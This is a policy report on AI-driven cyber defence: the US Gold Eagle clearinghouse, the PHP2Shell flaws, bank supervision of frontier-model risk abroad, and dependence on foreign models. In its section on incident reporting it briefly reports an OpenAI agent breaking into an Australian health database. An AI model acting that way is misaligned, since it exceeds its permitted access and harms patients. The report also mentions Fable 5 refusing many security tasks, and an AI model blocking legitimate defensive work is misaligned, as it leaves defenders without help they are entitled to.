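Section 2 contains six instructions, five of them due by 2 July. Two concern military and national security systems. Another expands a federal hiring programme for security specialists. The White House budget office had to look for existing grant money that could go to applicants "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection". That money would pay for finding more flaws rather than repairing them.

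The remaining two matter more to small operators. One requires CISA to issue directives and guidance, expand its services, and give state and local authorities and operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" easier access to security tools. Where appropriate, those tools can include covered frontier models, which are those that exceed the NSA's classified threshold. The other requires the Treasury to form the clearinghouse.

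Around the time Gold Eagle launched, CISA revised its repair deadlines, which now range from three days for high-risk flaws to 60 days for minor ones, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The deadlines bind only federal civilian agencies, but a hospital can use them as a guide.

The help is not guaranteed either. According to the Federal Register, the order depends on funding from Congress and gives nobody a right to enforce it. A community bank that asks for a tool and gets no answer therefore cannot sue to enforce the order.

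### How a flaw should move through Gold Eagle

The administration announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days after the order's deadline. At launch, the White House (2026) promised that Gold Eagle would reduce duplicate scanning, detect exploits faster and give defenders in government and business ranked, practical advice.

Suppose a large bank uses an AI model to examine an open-source component and finds a flaw. The same component is built into the software that small water utilities use to monitor pumps remotely. Ideally, Gold Eagle would already have told other participants that the bank was scanning this component, so they could look elsewhere. The bank submits its report, and the clearinghouse merges it with any duplicates and checks that the flaw is real. Engineers from industry and government then rank the confirmed flaws and help fix them, a senior official said in The Record's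 *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

Some reports then go to the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a platform where finders and software makers can deal with a flaw privately before anyone publishes it. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes Gold Eagle as a separate system that collects AI-generated reports and sends selected ones to VINCE. At the launch, however, Cybersecurity Dive described VINCE as the core of the programme and open to reports from anyone, so the boundary between the two systems isn't entirely clear.

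The CERT Coordination Center, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, runs VINCE and has coordinated the disclosure of flaws since 1988. The center and CISA decide how urgently to act on a flaw by answering a series of questions, such as whether attackers are already using it and how much harm an attack could do, rather than by ranking flaws with a numerical score.

In the example, the component's maintainers would write a patch, the company that sells the monitoring software would add it to its own product, and each utility would install the new version. Gold Eagle could help the maintainers with the patch and explain to utilities why installing the new version was urgent. But nobody has to report a flaw to Gold Eagle, and software makers and operators do not have to act on what it tells them.

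The Treasury houses the clearinghouse, with support from the defence department, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. At launch, the administration did not say which agency would run the clearinghouse day to day. CISA has since said it is helping to run it.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share flaws from some lawsuits and keeps what they share out of public records, if they meet its conditions. A senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without that law, which Congress had extended only to 30 September 2026, eleven weeks after the launch. K&L Gates warns that a report sent through a university's platform might not count as sharing with the government. Before submitting a flaw, a company should check whether the law is still in force and whether it covers reports sent that way. Independent researchers have less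 protection, because they rely on a Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith research, which does not stop a company from suing them.

There is little evidence of results. The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank reports, but gave no count of flaws confirmed or repaired. On 14 August, a CISA fact sheet described software that takes in AI-generated reports, checks them and removes duplicates. The clearest link to small operators is through WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing centre. Its *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* says that WaterISAC takes part in Gold Eagle and plans to pass useful findings to its members, who can also apply to join directly.

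### What the experts doubted

A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive asked security specialists whether the clearinghouse could deliver these benefits. They were most sceptical about scanning. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote an international standard on disclosing flaws, said that coordination "only works on the people inside the tent". Researchers outside the clearinghouse will keep scanning what they like. She thought stopping government agencies from duplicating each other's scans was more realistic.

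The specialists disagreed somewhat about the value of checking reports. Moussouris saw real value in a clearinghouse that confirmed findings and removed duplicates before passing them to maintainers. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, thought the worry about false reports was probably a bit outdated, because organisations had become better at using models such as Mythos. Both could be right, since a large company can filter its own findings, but a volunteer maintainer still has to read the reports strangers send.

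Moussouris said the CERT Coordination Center lacked the money for enough analysts to handle a programme the size of Gold Eagle. Without more analysts, reports could wait weeks or months, and Gold Eagle would have moved the backlog from the maintainers to the center.

A central store of unpatched flaws would also attract hackers. The same worry applies to the list that China's industry ministry keeps, although American companies can choose whether to contribute. Luta Security notes that CISA's own keys to a cloud service were exposed in a public code repository for six months. At the launch, officials were still building a way to share details of flaws without leaks. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that getting industry to take part could be one of the biggest challenges.

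Some critics would prefer not to create a new body. Alex Stamos, security chief at the firm Corridor, said the private sector was already doing a great job and that the government should restaff CISA instead of giving its role to the Treasury. Industry has at least three schemes of its own: Akrites, run by the Linux Foundation; Athena, run by Chainguard; and Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat. Chainguard therefore has a stake in how Gold Eagle turns out. The Treasury knows the large banks, which were among the first users of Mythos, but Moussouris said it lacked both the decades of trust that researchers had built with the CERT Coordination Center and their working relationships with CISA.

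The experts were most positive about telling people which patches to install and what to do when no patch exists. The government knows which industries foreign hackers and criminals are targeting, and a small utility has no other way to learn this. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, by the law firm Wiley, quotes CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, calling for "ruthless prioritization". Gold Eagle would probably do most good by sending small operators a short weekly list of patches and workarounds. Measuring results from the start, as Moussouris advises, is also important, because otherwise nobody could tell whether operators acted on the list.

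The clearinghouse also depends on older public services such as the CVE database, which banks and their suppliers use to identify flaws. The non-profit MITRE maintains it with federal money. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* (2026) reports that experts think the database is buckling under AI-driven threats, ageing technology and funding disputes. If it fell behind, a community bank's scanning software might not recognise a new flaw, even if Gold Eagle had ranked it well.

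### Money promised and help delivered

CISA offers critical infrastructure operators a free service that scans their internet-facing systems and sends them regular reports. The service suits small utilities well because they only have to sign up, though they must still fix whatever the scans find. CISA's advisers can help with that, but the agency shrank from about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 by the end of the year. Axios reported in April 2026 that the administration had also cut CISA's funding and proposed further cuts, and that the nominee to run the agency had been waiting more than a year for Senate approval. Stamos says the administration also froze many of CISA's partnerships with infrastructure operators.

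Local governments lost another source of free help when CISA stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center at the end of September 2025. The center warns state and local bodies, including many public utilities and hospitals, about attacks and helps them respond, but it now charges for membership. The fee may be small for a state government but hard for a town's water department to afford.

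Grants have been slow to arrive. A 2021 law set aside $1 billion over four years for state and local cybersecurity, and required states to pass most of the money on to local governments. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that by August 2024 about $172 million had gone to 33 states and territories for 839 projects. The average project received around $205,000, enough to replace some old equipment. A private rural hospital cannot apply for this money directly. Some states also provide people to help, such as Ohio's reserve of trained civilian volunteers, who can assist local governments.

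Technology companies have offered tools more readily than cash. Microsoft gives rural hospitals free security assessments and discounts on its products, and more than 550 hospitals had signed up by early 2025. The assessments identify problems but do not cover the cost of fixing them. Anthropic gives credits to Project Glasswing partners and donates to open-source groups, which helps small operators mainly through repairs to shared software. In April, Axios found that few of the organisations with access to Mythos Preview specialised in infrastructure security.

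| Help | Promised | Delivered to small operators |
|---|---|---|
| Covered frontier models | Easier access "where appropriate", under the order | Little public evidence so far |
| Gold Eagle | Ranked warnings and faster repairs | Findings passed on through WaterISAC, but no published count of repairs |
| CISA services | Expanded services, under the order | Free scanning, from an agency that lost nearly a third of its staff in 2025 |
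| Federal grants to states | $1 billion over four years | About $172 million awarded by August 2024 |
| Microsoft's rural hospital programme | Free assessments and discounts | More than 550 hospitals enrolled by early 2025 |

Even the figures in the last column mostly show that an operator received money or joined a programme, and don't show how many flaws it repaired as a result. A better measure would be how long small operators take to patch flaws that attackers are already using. CISA could partly track this time through its scans.

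### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An estimated 70% of websites run on PHP, from large news services to clinics' appointment pages. In October, PHP's maintainers fixed two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run commands on a web server remotely. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. The researchers told the maintainers privately, as the normal process requires.

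Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October. The emergency fixes came out on 21 October, so even careful administrators had no official patch to install for four days. Mass activity began shortly after the fixes were released.

Large organisations had other options. *PHP releases emergency fixes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that some of the world's biggest websites said hackers had targeted them. TechTarget reported that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites. A hospital could also limit access to its booking page, but it would then need people to answer the extra telephone calls.

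Once the patches were out, how fast a site could install them depended largely on who maintained its server. A clinic with its own server needed someone to install the update that day, while one that paid a hosting company to manage its website might have had nothing to do. Digital Matters (*PHP2Shell*, 2026) considers sites on PHP 8.1 or older the hardest to fix. The PHP project had ended security support for version 8.1 in December 2025, so the owners of those sites generally had to upgrade, which can break older programs, or find a patch from another supplier. Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions.

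The maintainers judged that the fix for a third, related flaw could wait for a routine release, which spared administrators a second emergency in the same week. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, explained that an attack would need "a very unlikely combination" of settings (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*). Gold Eagle is supposed to make this kind of judgement for thousands of flaws.

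The damage was smaller than many had feared. By 26 October, attackers had compromised decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation. Fast repair and the poor quality of many circulating exploits probably helped. But an intruder who breaks in quietly may not use the access for months, so the absence of reports in the first week is only weak evidence that small sites escaped.

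### Model, managed service or repaired product

The help that small operators could receive takes three main forms, which demand very different amounts of work from them.

| | Access to a model | A managed security service | Repair at the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it provides | A tool that finds flaws and suggests fixes | Outside staff who monitor and patch systems | A corrected product, ideally one that updates itself |
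| What the operator must do | Run the tool safely, check its findings and make the repairs | Choose a provider, grant access and agree when systems can go offline | Accept the update, or arrange a time for it |
| Main cost to the operator | Skilled staff time | A regular fee, unless someone else pays | Little, if the product is still supported |
| What it leaves unsolved | Products only the supplier can change | The same products, plus the risk of a break-in at the provider | Poor settings, weak passwords and abandoned products |

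Model access requires the most work from the operator, even though it sounds like the most generous form of help. Suppose CISA gave the rural hospital free use of a model as capable as Mythos Preview. The technician would have to connect it to the hospital's systems without disrupting care or exposing patient records, and sort through its findings. Many would concern commercial products whose code the hospital cannot change. The technician's backlog would grow unless the model also did much of the patching, and the hospital would have good reason to hesitate before letting it patch systems unsupervised. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* notes that the strongest results for AI in defence still come from controlled or pilot settings.

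A managed service gives the hospital the people it lacks. One team can look after dozens of hospitals and use what it learns from an attack on one to protect the others. The team is also better placed than any single hospital to use a restricted model well. But one break-in at the provider can expose every client, which is why Britain plans to regulate such providers and why public money should come with security conditions. The service also has to continue after the grant ends. Otherwise, the hospital will again have only one technician, with a longer list of known problems to fix.

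Fixing flaws at the supplier requires the least work from operators and helps the most organisations at once. When a hosting company updates PHP, thousands of small sites become safer without their owners doing anything. Gold Eagle and the industry schemes could help most here, by getting reports of flaws to the right supplier and lending engineers to volunteer maintainers. It would make sense to give model access mainly to those suppliers and to managed service providers, though a small operator with a skilled team could still apply.

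Some equipment will fall outside all three. If the company that made a water plant's controller has closed, no supplier can repair the controller, and an outside team can only isolate it from the rest of the network. A small utility may have to raise the money for a replacement from its customers. CSIS wants Congress to appropriate funds for small businesses, local utilities and the open-source community, and grants for replacing such equipment would be a good use of them.

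## Countries that rely on models built abroad

Most governments rely on foreign companies for the most capable AI models and do not decide who gets them. They cannot test a model before release unless the developer agrees, but they can set rules for their own banks and utilities, bargain for access and plan for the possibility of losing it. Bank supervisors were among the first to act, because trouble at one bank can quickly spread to others.

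### Banks with and without the model

In April 2026, the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve met the heads of large American banks to discuss Mythos Preview. Several American banks could soon use the model on their own systems. S&P Global (2026) reported that JPMorganChase was a launch partner in Project Glasswing and that Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and BNY had also gained access by early May. Euro-area banks still had no access on 8 May.

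Repairs to shared software help even banks without access to the model, but many banks also run their own decades-old systems, which Glasswing's partners had no reason to check. The Dutch bank ING worked with suppliers that had access to the model, but this presumably helped more with the suppliers' products than with ING's own code.

Japan's government intervened on behalf of its banks. On 24 April, Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama met the governor of the Bank of Japan and the heads of the three largest banks. She proposed a working group that "one might call a Japanese version of Project Glasswing", according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026). Unlike Project Glasswing, the group had no model to share.

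The group first met on 14 May with 36 members and a chair from the bank Mizuho, Okasaka reported for Reuters. *Working Group under the Public-Private Coordination Meeting* (Financial Services Agency, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Japan's AI Safety Institute and associations of regional and cooperative banks among the members. The agency keeps the discussions secret.

Two days earlier, officials from the three big banks had met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Tokyo. The American side signalled that it favoured giving them Mythos Preview, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The Japan Times' *Japanese government and banks granted access to Claude Mythos* reports that both then received it. The banks had in effect asked a foreign government for a private company's product, three weeks before Executive Order 14409 gave American officials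 a formal role in choosing partners.

The working group also considered what a bank should do if an attacker's model found far more flaws than the bank could patch. *Japan Eyes Financial System Shutdown in Mythos Attack* describes a draft measure to shut down the bank's systems. That could stop an intruder, but it would also stop customers' payments, so banks and supervisors would need to agree in advance who could order a shutdown and how long it could last. Small banks would probably fall behind on patching sooner. When a reporter asked how Japan would protect them, Katayama replied only that her agency supervises every bank and must prevent a loss of confidence. Small banks' associations can pass on the group's advice, but there is little public evidence that the banks will get extra money or tools.

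European banks waited longer for access to Mythos. On 21 April, Reuters cited sources who said Anthropic planned to provide it soon (*Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*, 2026). Twelve weeks later, Harriet Rees, an adviser to the British finance ministry, told Seers that very few banks in Britain had access, and that most of those were the local arms of American lenders (*UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*). The head of one of Britain's largest banks said the big lenders had no timetable for getting access. By then Anthropic had begun to supply the newer Mythos 5 outside the United States, in coordination with the US government.

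Michael Theurer of Germany's central bank complained that banks knew they had a problem but could not analyse it without Anthropic's model, Mythos Preview. *Banks worried* reports that he wanted Europe to make an official request. The European Commission met Anthropic, and Banking Exchange reported that it was looking for a way to let European banks test their defences with the model.

The wait may have done less harm than these complaints suggest. Singapore's digital ministry told Parliament in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had comparable hacking capabilities and was more widely available (MDDI, 2026). A European bank could have started searching for software flaws with that model, although the public version's safeguards might have blocked some of the work.

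### What bank rules already require

Financial supervisors could demand better security without access to Mythos Preview. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. According to the law firm Linklaters (2026), it requires a board-approved system for managing technology risks, ways to detect and respond to attacks, and certain terms in contracts with technology suppliers. A bank must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. The most important firms must also undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years. British rules require banks to set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service and show they can stay within it.

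Using DORA, the European Central Bank (ECB) gave the largest euro-area banks until 31 October to submit a plan with a budget, a timetable and named responsibilities (Buch, 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). In the short term, the banks had to concentrate on patching faster, detecting intruders and checking their suppliers, starting with systems exposed to the internet. Later they should replace equipment that no longer receives updates. The ECB also postponed an annual questionnaire by five months to free up staff for this work.

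The letter sets no deadline for installing a patch, so banks and supervisors can still disagree about what is fast enough. But a supervisor will discuss each plan with the bank and monitor its progress, which makes the letter harder to ignore than the NCSC's advice to British organisations.

The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and financial markets (the ESAs) warned that annual security tests may no longer be enough. Simulated attacks every three years look even less adequate, because OpenAI's newest models routinely solve AISI's hardest cyber range, which was unsolved only months earlier. But the ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) adds no new requirements and lets firms adapt their measures to their size and risk.

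This flexibility spares a small bank from buying AI tools that it has no staff to run. It also leaves a weakness. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the whole financial system, has warned that the least protected institution could endanger the others. Startmag reports that Frank Elderson, a senior ECB official, wants banks to fix even minor flaws immediately because a model can combine several into a serious attack. A small bank would need more staff to do that, and neither the ECB's letter nor the ESAs' statement provides funding for them.

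Supervision of suppliers may help small banks more, since many rent their main systems from outside companies. The ESAs directly oversee technology providers that are critical to the financial sector, and plan to examine in 2027 how well those providers are prepared for AI attacks. Rohit Dhawan, another adviser to the British finance ministry, told Seers that Britain could also designate AI companies as critical providers. British regulators could then require a California developer to provide information and meet minimum resilience standards, but they could not overrule an American export order.

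### Minimum rules in the UAE and directions in Singapore

The UAE Cyber Security Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Security Policy* sets minimum requirements for organisations that adopt AI, wherever the model was built. They must keep an inventory of their AI systems, install patches promptly, control access to training data and have people oversee critical decisions. They must also prepare for attacks on the AI itself and report incidents.

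These requirements resemble the British code for AI users. The government's summary calls them requirements, but it does not mention penalties, inspectors or support for small organisations. It says systems should be tested but does not specify who should test them. Like the British code, the policy does not cover organisations that use no AI.

Singapore's Cybersecurity Act lets the Cyber Security Agency (CSA) issue enforceable directions to owners of critical infrastructure. The agency began with a non-binding advisory in April, which Baker McKenzie (2026) took as a sign of what it expected. On 5 May, the agency wrote to the boards of all critical infrastructure owners and told them to review their risks.

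Singapore then made binding changes in July. *Singapore tightens rules governing critical services sectors to counter AI cyberthreats* (Lee, 2026) describes an updated code for 11 sectors, including water, health care, energy and banking. The whole board is now accountable for cybersecurity, whereas one director with relevant knowledge used to be enough. Owners of critical systems must also use an intrusion detector developed by the defence ministry, and they have until the end of 2027 to obtain the top security certificate for the systems that support those critical systems. Another code will cover infrastructure that runs in the cloud.

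The detector is probably the most useful of these measures against fast attacks, and no foreign company can withdraw it. The certificate may help less, because a company can spend a year preparing for it while models keep improving.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency pays up to 70% of the cost of hiring outside security advisers for small businesses (CSA, 2026). A resilience centre offers check-ups and helps firms recover from attacks. This support is closer to the managed service a rural hospital needs than free access to a model would be, although firms may still have to make the repairs themselves. The agency also pays up to 70% of the cost of experiments with AI in cyber defence and will publish inconclusive results as well as successes, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore to hold CII boards accountable as AI reshapes OT threat landscape*.

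Singapore has found it harder to test models itself. In May, MDDI said that the government did not have Mythos Preview and had to judge the risk from published evaluations, threat intelligence and its contacts with developers. On 12 June, Singapore signed an agreement with Microsoft to explore ways of getting frontier models for testing (The Straits Times, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, 2026). In October, it signed another with Anthropic that covers evaluation. CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026) reports that the agreement also covers incident response. But an Anthropic executive said that Singapore would not get priority access to unreleased models. Organisations there can apply, like anyone else, to the company's programme for verified security professionals (Koh, *Anthropic to work with Singapore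 to evaluate AI models for safety*, 2026). AISI, by contrast, has tested several leading models before release.

| | What is binding | Who tests | What small operators receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Existing bank supervision; no published new duties from the working group | Banks with access to a model | Advice through their associations |
| Euro area | DORA | Banks, with simulated attacks on the most important | Requirements scaled to their size |
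| UAE | Minimum requirements for AI adopters, with no penalties in the official summary | Not specified in the summary | No support in the summary |
| Singapore | The Cybersecurity Act and its code for critical infrastructure | Infrastructure owners; the government tests models it can obtain | Up to 70% of the cost of advice, and a recovery centre |

### How the June order affected other countries

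The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 initially made no exception for allies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or a contractual remedy, some in the middle of a task. When the Commerce Department first eased the controls on Mythos 5, its list of approved partners included only American institutions.

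The immediate damage to foreign cyber defence was probably small. Fable 5 already refused many security tasks, only a few partners had Mythos 5, and the order did not name Mythos Preview, so Japan's banks presumably kept access to it. The larger effect was on planning. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that normal continuity plans cover a supplier's breakdown, but not an order from the supplier's government to stop.

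The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, reports that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called the order "another wake-up call". Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance in 2013, expects the order to cause similarly lasting distrust. He counts 46 governments funding about 135 projects to build their own AI capacity. Many of these projects must have started before June, so the count does not measure the order's effect.

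Singapore's response was more resigned. On 7 July, MDDI (2026) told Parliament that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access, and that the country should be "realistic" and use several providers. Using several providers would have helped in June, when the order covered one company, but would help much less if Washington restricted every American developer at once.

Countries that depend on foreign models also depend on foreign developers to report accidents. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health database in June, and Australia's prime minister made the incident public only in September, Koh reports. In the spring, Anthropic had signed an agreement with Australia and promised to share findings with Australia's AI Safety Institute, according to Anthropic (2026). Such an agreement gives no warning of another developer's mistake. The Australian Government (2026)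 also describes the Anthropic agreement as a statement of "shared understanding and intent", which suggests it is not legally binding.

In October, Singapore's security minister, K. Shanmugam, said that his government and several others had asked leading AI companies to warn them early and be open about incidents immediately (AsiaOne, *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning*, 2026). Anthropic promised to share information as quickly as it responsibly could, but set no deadline. A government could make prompt reporting a condition of selling a model in its market, as the EU has done. A country with a small market has less leverage, so several countries might have to adopt the condition together.

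### Four ways to reduce the risk

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most countries cannot build their own frontier models and should combine several cheaper protections. The table compares the main choices.

| Choice | Cost | Capability | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed allied access | Low: diplomacy and the developer's fees | The best models | High, because the producing country can break its promise |
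| Domestic models | Very high and rising | Probably behind the frontier | Lower, though the chips may still come from abroad |
| Open-weight models | Moderate: mainly hardware and staff | Some months behind the best closed models | Low for a downloaded model, high for its successor |
| Shared testing | Low | Knowledge of the risks, but no tool | High, because developers must still provide access |

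An access guarantee would give a country's banks and utilities the strongest tools at the lowest cost, but its value depends on trust that it will be honoured. Woodward and Rogoyski compare it with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis, and Europe built its own system despite decades of alliance. US policy on AI has changed faster. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration gave 18 close allies preferential treatment under its export rules for chips and advanced models. The group included Japan and Britain but not Singapore or the UAE. The Trump administration cancelled the rules in May, before their main obligations took effect.

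A useful guarantee of access would need to go beyond listing friendly countries, for example by naming the banks, utilities and security firms that would keep access during a dispute and requiring notice before any withdrawal. The United States has some reason to agree, because an attack on a British or Japanese bank could spread to American ones. The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, made a similar argument in July when he called for more cooperation from Washington. In the EU, the Commission and the cybersecurity agency are due to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how AI companies can give European organisations access to advanced models for cyber defence, but it will not oblige any company to do so.

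Domestic models offer more control, but the cost of training a frontier model grows 2 to 3.5 times each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At those rates, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost between $8 billion and $43 billion in three years. The United States and China also control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. Better training methods can lower the cost, as Anthropic's relatively small training runs suggest, but a newcomer would have to discover those methods or hire people who know them. A country could more realistically build a specialised tool for finding flaws. Singapore is developing some of its own defensive AI tools, partly to avoid depending on any one supplier.

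An open-weight model is the cheapest protection against a sudden loss of access, since no foreign government can switch off a copy that runs on local machines. But running one takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and if each takes half a byte, the weights alone fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, or 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. A national computing centre or a group of banks could run it, but a small water company could not.

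Kimi K3 performed well below the best American models in the test by AISI and CAISI, but that test measured exploit writing and network attacks. A bank mostly needs a model that finds and repairs flaws, and a model could be better at that than its attack scores suggest. The main political risk is that China could stop its companies from publishing new models, perhaps after someone used one to attack Chinese interests. A country that relied on Kimi K3 would keep its copy while attackers moved on to stronger models.

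Governments can also share testing. In November 2024, institutes and government bodies from nine countries and the EU formed an international network, whose members include Japan, Singapore, Australia, Britain and the United States. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Singapore led the tests for data leaks and fraud, and Britain led the cybersecurity tests. Kerry wants the United States to use the network to review leading models with its partners. Singapore would then have better evidence about a model like Mythos Preview than published reports and conversations with developers provide.

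Shared testing would save money because one institute could run an expensive cyber range for everyone. Other members could contribute tests based on software that matters locally, such as Japanese banking systems. But the developer would have to let the testing institute share its results, and the institute might still withhold the details that defenders most need, such as how an attack worked. Even a full report would mainly help a government decide which organisations to warn and how urgently, and a bank's software would still need to be repaired.

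A country with a limited budget could take part in shared testing, keep an open-weight model ready on local hardware and negotiate access for the organisations that protect many others. It would also have to keep paying for ordinary security. Woodward and Rogoyski argued in August that attacks using AI still relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and failed where basic security was sound. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its better-protected test network, which weakened that argument. However, no security team was watching the network, and a bank in Frankfurt or Singapore can hire such a team even if it has no access to a frontier model.
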